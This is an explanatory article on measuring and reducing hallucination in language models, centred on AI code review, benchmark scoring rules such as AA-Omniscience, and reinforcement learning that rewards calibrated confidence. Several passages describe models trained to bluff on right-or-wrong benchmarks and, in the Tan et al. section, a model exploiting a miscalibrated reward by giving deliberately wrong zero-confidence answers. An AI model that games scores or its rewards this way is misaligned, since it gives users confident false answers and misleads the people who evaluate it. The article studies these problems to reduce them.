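# Reducing and measuring hallucination in deployed language models, with a focus on code review

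## What a hallucination is and how one is counted

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Occasionally the text contains a statement that is false or unsupported by the model's material, written in the same confident tone as the rest. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination, though some prefer the word confabulation. Code review, in which someone reads and criticises a change to a program before it takes effect, is a good place to study hallucination because a reader can check each remark against the code.

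*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for checking AI review comments against code, gives a small example. A programmer edits a few lines of Java that look up a user and display the result. The old code waited for the lookup to finish (a synchronous call). The new code lets the program continue during the lookup (an asynchronous call) and returns a server error if the lookup fails. An AI reviewer warns that the change looks "vulnerable to SQL injection" and recommends prepared statements. SQL injection is an attack in which someone enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data, and the program runs them. Prepared statements are a standard remedy for this real weakness, but the edited lines build no database query, and the old code passed the same user ID to the same service.

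### What a reviewer has to go on

On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, a change usually arrives as a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines this as a proposal to merge changes from one branch (a separate line of work on the same program) into another. The pull request includes a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises reviewers to go through the changes file by file and comment on specific ones. AI tools now write these review comments too. A diff leaves out most of the program. In the SQL example, it contains the call to the lookup but not the code that the call runs.

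Compiling or running generated code can expose hallucinations in it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists typical examples, including a call to `np.linear_regression`, a function that does not exist in the Python library NumPy. Running that line produces an error. In languages such as Java, the compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can execute, rejects many such mistakes before the code runs. A review comment is prose, so it can't be checked this way. Carrying out the comment's suggestion and seeing what breaks catches only some hallucinations. A programmer who believed the SQL warning could add a needless check on the user ID, and the program would still compile and probably pass its tests. A person or another model therefore has to read the comment next to the diff.

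### False about the world, or unsupported by the material

A model can make a false statement about the world, such as giving the wrong year for a battle. It can also make a statement that the material it was given, such as a document or a diff, does not support. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the first a factuality hallucination and the second a faithfulness hallucination. A statement that the material does support is called grounded.

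The SQL comment is ungrounded because nothing in the diff justifies it, although unchecked input in a database query is dangerous in general. If the lookup code does paste the user ID straight into a query, the warning is correct by luck.

An ungrounded statement either contradicts the input or adds to it. The SQL warning is an addition. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues give an example of a contradiction, a review comment with the instruction to call `isPresent()` on the value returned by `getHeader`. That method belongs to Java's `Optional`, a wrapper that may or may not hold a value. The new code calls `.length()` on the same value, which works on a plain string but not on an `Optional`, so the comment contradicts the diff.

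*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) introduced this split for news summaries, calling contradictions or misrepresentations intrinsic and additions extrinsic. Trained annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by the journalists themselves. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and most of those were additions. Over 90% of the additions were wrong, but one system's summary correctly supplied "2016" for a London mayoral election when the article never mentioned the year. Contradictions can also be true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a text that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998, the correct year.

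Whether it is a fault to add true information that isn't in the source depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions in a summary if the background knowledge is sound. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues are stricter about code review comments. They hold that even a factually grounded comment may count as a hallucination if it falls outside the scope of the change, for instance by raising an unrelated security concern. That seems reasonable for a tool that interrupts programmers at work, though it also penalises useful comments that draw on knowledge from outside the diff.

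The technical terms vary more between papers than the ideas do. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, defines "extrinsic" relative to the model's training data instead of the document it is given. *HalluJudge* classifies comments that don't match the diff as intrinsic errors, even though its own SQL example is plainly an addition. Because benchmarks use different definitions, comparing their scores partly compares the definitions, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns.

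*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone who reports a hallucination should state what served as the truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Each claim, or single checkable statement, is then judged true, false or unknown, and an output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. Unknown claims don't automatically count. *HalluJudge* uses a stricter rule, under which a claim is grounded only if the diff fully entails it, so an unknown claim counts as ungrounded. If the SQL warning means that the edit is at fault, it is false and fails under both rules. If it is about the whole program, it is unknown and fails only under the stricter rule.

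### Two stages of training

In initial training, or pre-training, developers feed the model a huge amount of text and adjust it to assign a higher probability to the text that actually came next. The model learns grammar, facts and programming languages this way. The procedure rewards likely text, but a likely sentence may be unsupported. Maynez and colleagues made the same criticism of training summarisers to match reference summaries word by word. A warning about SQL injection is likely to appear near a user ID in a code review, which may be why the model produced the comment, although this is a guess.

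Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers fine-tune the model on worked examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Gao and colleagues point out that worked examples give no explicit signal about what the model must not write, whereas a low score can. But if "I don't know" gets no marks and a lucky guess gets full marks, training favours guessing.

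### Claims, responses and questions

Suppose a model gets ten questions, each with one right answer, and replies to each with a short paragraph. It abstains twice, meaning it declines to answer or says it doesn't know, and makes no claims in those two responses. The other eight responses contain five claims each, forty in total. Five of the eight responses answer the question correctly and three get it wrong. Six of the forty claims are false. Four of these are in the three wrong responses, and the other two are stray details in two of the correct ones. The numbers are invented, but each of the rates below could arguably be called "the" hallucination rate.

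| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, out of all claims | 6 / 40 | 15% |
| Responses with at least one false claim, out of all responses | 5 / 10 | 50% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 3 / 10 | 30% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions the model attempted | 3 / 8 | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions the model failed to answer correctly | 3 / 5 | 60% |

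*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses the 30% version as its hallucination rate and reports the 37.5% version separately as the error rate among answered questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, uses the 60% version. Its denominator also includes partly correct answers, but there are none in this example.

These rates can move in different directions. If the model added five more true statements to each of its eight answers, the claim rate would halve to 7.5% and the other four rates would not change. If it instead correctly answered the two questions on which it abstained, it would make no new mistakes, but the *AA-Omniscience* rate would rise from 60% to 100%, because its three wrong answers would be its only failures. That rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't give the correct answer. Someone who wants to know how often they will run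 into a wrong answer needs the 30% figure.

Real reports show the same spread. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, compares gpt-5-thinking with the older o3. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT use, with web browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 12.7% of o3's claims and 4.5% of the newer model's, a drop of 65%. The share of responses with at least one major error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%, a drop of 78%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the hallucination rate without web access fell only from 46% to 40%, a drop of about 13%. These figures differ in more than the unit counted. The claim rate includes minor errors, the response rate doesn't, and SimpleQA uses a different kind of question. A headline could accurately report any one of the three reductions. Liu and colleagues reasonably ask what was measured when a technique "reduces hallucinations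 by 40%".

Splitting text into claims takes judgement too. Liu and colleagues want "X is likely true" distinguished from "X is true", because a hedge changes how strong the claim is.

*HalluJudge* counts a whole review comment as hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the diff doesn't support. Comments with more claims are therefore more likely to be counted as hallucinated. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being unsupported, a comment with one claim would be counted as hallucinated 5% of the time, and a comment with five claims about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

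### Checking the checkers

Somebody has to decide which comments are hallucinated, and a tool that does this job makes mistakes of its own. Take 100 invented review comments, which a human annotator and an automatic checker have both labelled:

| | Human: hallucinated | Human: grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: hallucinated | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Checker: grounded | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

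Precision is the share of flagged comments that are hallucinated, here 16 of 24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hallucinated comments that the checker flags, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73, and it drops sharply if either one is poor. Accuracy is a bad guide here because a checker that never flagged anything would agree with the human on 80 comments, compared with 88 for this checker. The same measures apply to a reviewer hunting for bugs, where an invented bug lowers precision and a missed one lowers recall.

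These calculations treat the human's label as correct, but humans disagree with each other. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If the checker in the table were a second person, the two annotators would agree on 88% of the comments. One would label 20% of the comments "hallucinated" and the other 24%, so if both labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76, or 65.6%. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, which here is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Gao and colleagues, using the customary labels, call 0.59 "moderate" and 0.73 "substantial".

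Published agreement values for code review vary. The annotators for *HalluJudge* reached 0.78, 0.81 and 0.84 in three successive rounds. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) reports 0.36 in a first pilot round on review comments and 0.56 in a second. Its later figure of 0.98 was measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements, so it is weak evidence of whether two people working alone would reach the same verdict. The difference in tasks may explain part of the gap between the papers, since these annotators followed a flowchart with several types of hallucination and an "unsure" category, while those for *HalluJudge* chose between two labels.

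Human labelling is slow, so most large evaluations use a judge model, a language model that grades the output of another. In one of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5, the judge was o3. It listed the factual claims in a response, checked them on the web in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure. In the test on ChatGPT-style prompts, OpenAI's judge and human graders agreed on 75% of claims. OpenAI staff looked into the disagreements and found that the judge tended to have caught errors that the humans had missed.

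The 75% agreement between the judge and humans is some reassurance, but it isn't corrected for chance. If both had marked 12.7% of claims as wrong, the rate the judge found for o3, random labelling would have produced about 78% agreement. Chance agreement would be lower in a validation sample with more false claims, so 75% would be stronger evidence that the judge is reliable.

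## Tests that penalise wrong answers: the OpenAI analysis and AA-Omniscience

In an ordinary exam, a blank and a wrong answer both earn nothing, so it makes sense to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models are scored the same way, and that developers who train models to do well on these tests are teaching the models to bluff. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. The paper contains a mathematical proof about pre-training and an independent, less formal argument about what happens afterwards.

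### Why pre-training leads to errors

The proof links writing a statement to judging one. If a model can't tell valid statements from errors, it will write some errors.

Take a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors, and suppose that the training text contains only valid ones. A test of judgement mixes the two, with half the items drawn from the training text and half picked at random from the errors. A language model can sit this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above 1/E, count the model's verdict as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The model can misjudge an item in two ways:

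- An error has a probability above 1/E. The model will then sometimes write it.
- A valid statement has a probability of 1/E or less. After pre-training, the model puts roughly as much of its total probability below the cut-off as the training text does. If a lot of the valid text sits down there, so does a lot of the model's output. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that output, because there are V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest is errors.

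Adding the two together gives the bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − V/E − δ

Here δ is the calibration gap, the difference between the model's total probability above the cut-off and the training text's. Pre-training tends to shrink δ because, if the gap were large, scaling all the model's probabilities above the cut-off up or down would improve its predictions of the text.

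Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns to recognise misspelled words and rarely writes them. But there is no pattern to birthdays, so if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are using a method from Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for a simpler setting without prompts or abstention.

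The guaranteed 20% is approximate, which matters for small collections of facts. The full theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This is 12 percentage points for a million examples, which would cut the guaranteed 20% to roughly 8%, but only 1.5 points for 100 million. The theorem also assumes that the facts are random and that each can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher because real training text contains mistakes that the model can copy.

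None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product, although some researchers have argued that it is. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, and the bound allows this because the program is badly calibrated to its training text, where "I don't know" is much less common. Post-training could in principle push a language model in the same direction.

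### What right-or-wrong marking rewards

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. Even a guess at a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which scores software patches by whether they pass a set of tests. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its grading guide may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

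They propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be before answering. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (The paper prints the penalty at this threshold as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

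Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues add two requirements. First, the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, a model that often abstains and one that usually answers could each be right under some penalty, and nobody can say which is better. Second, the penalties should be part of the main benchmarks that developers already compete on. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't outweigh all the other benchmarks.

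OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The first three rows of the table give its results, and the last three give the models' scores under the scoring rule, in points per 100 questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% | 0% |
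| Wrong | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% | 100% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Score at t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Score at t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | −56 | −201 | 0 |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy alone, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers, and any threshold above about 4% ranks it below the newer model. If the two models have the same knowledge, o4-mini guessed on 51 more questions out of every 100 and got only two of them right.

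The newer model is still far from reliable. When it answers, it is right only 46% of the time (22 out of 48), so at either threshold it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody told the models about these penalties. A model that can act on a stated threshold should abstain more as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and suggest checking it by running the same test at several thresholds.

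### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* applies a penalty of this kind. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, discarded ambiguous ones and tested the rest on leading models to make sure the questions were hard. *AA-Omniscience* acknowledges that using GPT-5 could favour OpenAI's models.

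Each question has one short, exact answer. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in millions of BTU per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. Models have no web access or other tools. The prompt invites them to admit when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model marks the answers, and its instructions are strict in places. In one example, "1.5" is marked wrong because the reference answer is NumPy version "1.5.0". In another, a reply counts as an abstention because it begins by admitting ignorance, even though it then names the right philosopher as one of two possibilities.

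The main score, originally called the Omniscience Index and now the Net Score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. This is the Kalai rule with t = 0.5, except that the prompt doesn't mention the threshold. A model that abstains when it is 70% confident is following the prompt reasonably, but its expected score would be higher if it answered.

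The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions not answered correctly shows how often a user would get a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model released in September, got 67.2% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the remaining 32.8%, which is 23.8% of all the questions. Its index was 67.2 − 23.8, or about 43.

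Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had lower accuracy (65.4%) and a lower hallucination rate (63.6%). It gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions, so its index was also about 43. The newer model answered more questions, and the extra right and wrong answers cancelled out in the index.

The table below compares these results with others. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, except for Fable 5.2's score, which is published.

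| Model | Version of the test | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Index or Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | original | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | original | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | original | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 67 |

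Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 each got 22% of the questions wrong, but Fable 5 gave four times as many right answers. The hallucination rate alone would make Haiku look like the better model.

The Fable figures reflect more than one model, because Anthropic's service passes some questions flagged by its safety filters to another Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its benchmarks. These were mostly scientific questions, including some from *AA-Omniscience*.

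*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The announcement doesn't give either model's accuracy. If Astra got 62% of the questions right and Sol 58%, wrong answers would have fallen from about 39% of all questions to 19%, and the index would have risen from about 19 to 43. Astra would then score about the same as Fable 5.1 on the index, with fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones.

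### The current scores

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the question set. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 1.1 as a set of 3,000 questions, without those that had become too easy or the 600 it had made public. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, and most models do worse on the new one. Results on the new public questions closely match those on the private ones, which suggests that models aren't just reciting leaked answers.

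Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a Net Score of 67. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. They get fewer than 4% of all questions wrong, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2, but they also get fewer right. Fable 5.2 has the three highest Net Scores (67, 65 and 64) at different effort settings, so neither Gemini model can be above 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, their accuracy can be at most about 66%, so they must abstain or answer only partly on at least about a third of the questions.

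Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose one of the Gemini models gets 60% right and 1.6% wrong. It would overtake Fable 5.2 once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded about 1.8 times the credit for a right one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 65%. Fable 5.2 is more useful to someone who will check the answer anyway, while the Gemini model is probably more useful to someone who will act on the answer without checking.

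LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. This fits OpenAI's point that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. But a model that refused every question would top the hallucination-rate leaderboard with a rate of 0%. It would score 0 on the main index, which would have placed it fourth of 36 models at the launch in 2025 but would place it far from the top today.

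When the hallucination rate is part of a larger score, a model can also lose points by learning more answers. In Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, accuracy on this test has a weight of 10%, and 100% minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model that gets 67 questions right and 24 wrong and abstains on 9 earns 6.7 points for accuracy and about 1.4 for not hallucinating, or 8.1 in total. If it learned the answers to those nine questions, its hallucination rate would rise from 73% to 100%, as in the earlier ten-question example. Its total would fall to 7.6 while its Net Score rose from 43 to 52, which makes the Net Score the better target for developers.

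### How much the marking explains

Kalai and colleagues show that right-or-wrong marking gives developers a reason to produce models that guess. They don't show how much of the guessing it causes, since they didn't train the same model under both rules. (Other researchers have trained models with such penalties, as a later section describes.)

The launch results of *AA-Omniscience* give some reason to doubt that how benchmarks are marked fully explains hallucination. Anthropic and OpenAI were competing on much the same public benchmarks in 2025, yet Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 a rate of 81%. Something in how each company trains its models must also matter a good deal.

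Later results also complicate the claim that specialised tests do little good. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model of late 2025 scored 13 on the index with 53% accuracy, 14 points above Grok 4. Those figures imply that it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate between 80% and 90%. A year later, Google's models were at 4% on the revised questions. Google was very probably trying to improve on this measure.

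Artificial Analysis, however, had by then done roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company dropped three older tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding from its main index and added *AA-Omniscience* and other new ones. The timing fits their argument but proves little, because models improved in many other ways over the same year.

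Not every developer responded by making its models more cautious. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the index, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. A model can raise its score by knowing more even if it also guesses more often when it doesn't know, and guessing is a good strategy when the penalty for a wrong answer is only 1.

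### What abstaining costs

One objection to penalising wrong answers is that people want answers. A chatbot that says "I don't know" to half of all questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, would annoy many users even if every abstention were justified. Ordinary users would see fewer abstentions than these scores suggest, because SimpleQA and *AA-Omniscience* use deliberately hard questions. But the abstentions they did see could still annoy them, and the scoring rule doesn't penalise a model for abstaining.

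Models may also decline questions they would have answered correctly. The published *AA-Omniscience* measures don't show how often this happens, because an abstention looks the same whether the model had no idea or was 90% sure. Finding out would require asking those questions again and insisting on an answer. The SimpleQA comparison is weak evidence that the loss can be small, since gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions and was only two points less accurate than o4-mini. But they are different models, and the newer one may have known more.

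A threshold also helps only if the model's confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If its confidence is the same for both, the threshold will remove both or neither. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models have some usable signal about whether they are right, and the GPT-6 Astra result, with fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, is encouraging.

Choosing the threshold is harder. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong film date, and one benchmark can't reflect every use. Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. *AA-Omniscience* considers lowering its penalty from 1 to 0.5 in future. Answering would then raise a model's expected score whenever its confidence was above one third. This would reduce the advantage of refusing and encourage more guessing.

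### Remembering facts and reading a diff

*AA-Omniscience* tests a model's recall of facts. Software engineering is one of its subjects, with questions such as which error JavaScript throws when a program tries to delete a property through `super`. A code reviewer needs that kind of knowledge, and a model that invents facts about a programming language will write bad comments. But the model gets no document or diff, so the test can't detect comments that misread the code under review, such as a warning about SQL injection in a change that contains no database query.

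The argument about facts seen only once doesn't cover this kind of error either, because the relevant fact is in the diff, however rare it was in the training text. A closer parallel is a test in which Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". Everything it needed was in the question, but in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's failure to the model being poorly suited to the task, partly because language models process text in chunks of several letters. Neither more knowledge nor more willingness to abstain would have fixed the counting, though abstaining would have avoided the false answer.

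Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful and answers are still marked only right or wrong, the model scores better by guessing than by abstaining.

The scoring rule carries over to code review because a reviewer can abstain by not commenting. But staying silent can also be a mistake, since it may leave a real bug unreported. Suppose a correct warning earns 1 point and a false one loses 3, as at t = 0.75. If missing a real bug carries no penalty, the reviewer should comment only when it is more than 75% sure. If missing the bug loses 2 points, the reviewer should comment whenever its confidence is above 3/(1 + 3 + 2), or 50%. A team that worries more about missed bugs than about wasted time should therefore accept more false warnings.

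## Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for not guessing

Developers can discourage guessing by penalising wrong answers in training as well as in tests. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance tried this on a small open model. They aimed for the behavioural calibration that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, in which a model answers only if its chance of being right exceeds a threshold chosen by the user.

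### How a reward for right answers teaches guessing

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

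Suppose out of eight attempts, one is a lucky guess, five are wrong and two say "I don't know". The average reward is 1/8. The lucky guess scores 7/8 above the average, and the other seven attempts score 1/8 below it. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with this kind of reward. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident even though it solved more problems.

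### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Wu and colleagues first gave the model a random threshold t with each problem and scored it by the rule from the previous section: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. They attributed the failure to the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once.

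He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in how the training algorithm, GRPO, scales rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts are wrong and half abstain. A wrong answer earns −1 at a confidence threshold of t = 0.5 and −9 at t = 0.9, but after scaling it counts as −1 in both cases and an abstention counts as +1, so the difference in penalty is lost. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the model got almost no information about the threshold.

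He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where the penalties would otherwise dominate. Their model, which has 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), then abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested at the higher threshold.

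### Rewarding honest confidence

Wu and colleagues had more success when they asked the model to state its confidence c, between 0 and 1, after each answer. Let v be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

v − (c − v)²

The first term rewards being right. The second subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which forecasters call the Brier score. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is

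p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when c equals p, so a model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if it states 0.6, 0.20 if it states 1, and 0 if it states 0. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. A model that states c = p averages p², so it can also increase its reward by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

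This reward is the threshold rule averaged over every threshold. Multiplying the rule's three rewards by 2(1 − t) and adding 2t − 1 turns them into 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. An answer with confidence c counts as given at thresholds up to c and as an abstention above c, so its average reward is 2c − c² if it is right and −c² if it is wrong. Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a logarithmic reward that punishes confident mistakes more heavily.

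The reward must include a term for being right, because without it a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained models on the Brier score alone, and their accuracy fell to almost zero. If the reward for being right is kept but the weight of the Brier score is doubled, a model that reports its true chance p of being right has an expected reward of 2p² − p. This is negative when p is below 50%, so on hard questions a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores zero, does better. Accuracy on the hardest questions in one reading test fell from 21% to 10%. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging over thresholds, as Wu and colleagues do, never makes a deliberate error the higher-scoring choice.

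### Withholding an answer or flagging a claim

Once the model has stated a confidence, a simple rule can replace the answer with "I don't know" if that confidence is below the user's threshold. The user can change the threshold without retraining the model.

Wu and colleagues also trained the model to flag individual claims. It writes its solution in steps, each with a confidence score and a short reason for any doubt. The interface highlights steps whose confidence falls below the threshold rather than deleting them, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

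The training problems come with a correct final answer but no marks for the individual steps, so Wu and colleagues combined the step confidences into one number and based the reward on it. Multiplying the confidences lets the model be overconfident about each step. Ten steps at 80% give a product of about 11%, which may be a fair estimate for the whole solution even if several steps are wrong. If the lowest confidence is used instead, the model has to give at least one step 11% to express the same overall estimate, which encourages it to identify its weakest step.

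The second method worked better for flagging. When GPT-5 judged the steps, a correct step had a higher confidence than an incorrect one 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the product and 62% before training. The figure for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was 72%, but 89% of Gemini's claims were correct, compared with only 54% of the small model's.

### A small model against much larger ones

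Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of mathematics problems. Their main baseline was the same model trained only to give right answers. They also asked several leading models of 2025 to state their confidence, without training them to do so. The hardest test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest questions in AIME, an American mathematics competition.

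In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate. A model that is right 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 90% has a gap of 0.30. The last column is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Model | Right | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
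| Qwen3-4B before this training | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for right answers | 36% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for honest confidence too | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| o4-mini | 53% | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

Ordinary training mostly increased what the model knew, rather than its ability to recognize what it didn't know. Accuracy rose by 7 points and calibration error fell by 7 points, which implies that average confidence stayed at about 92%. With the confidence reward, average confidence fell to about 57% and the model became much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

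Wu and colleagues' headline comparison with GPT-5 measures improvement rather than final performance. It shows how much the ratio of right to wrong answers rises when the model can abstain, averaged over all thresholds. On a logarithmic scale, one version of the small model gained 0.806 and GPT-5 gained 0.207, so the ratio was multiplied by about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 started far ahead and ended with about 2.6 right answers for every wrong one, compared with about 1.4 for the small model.

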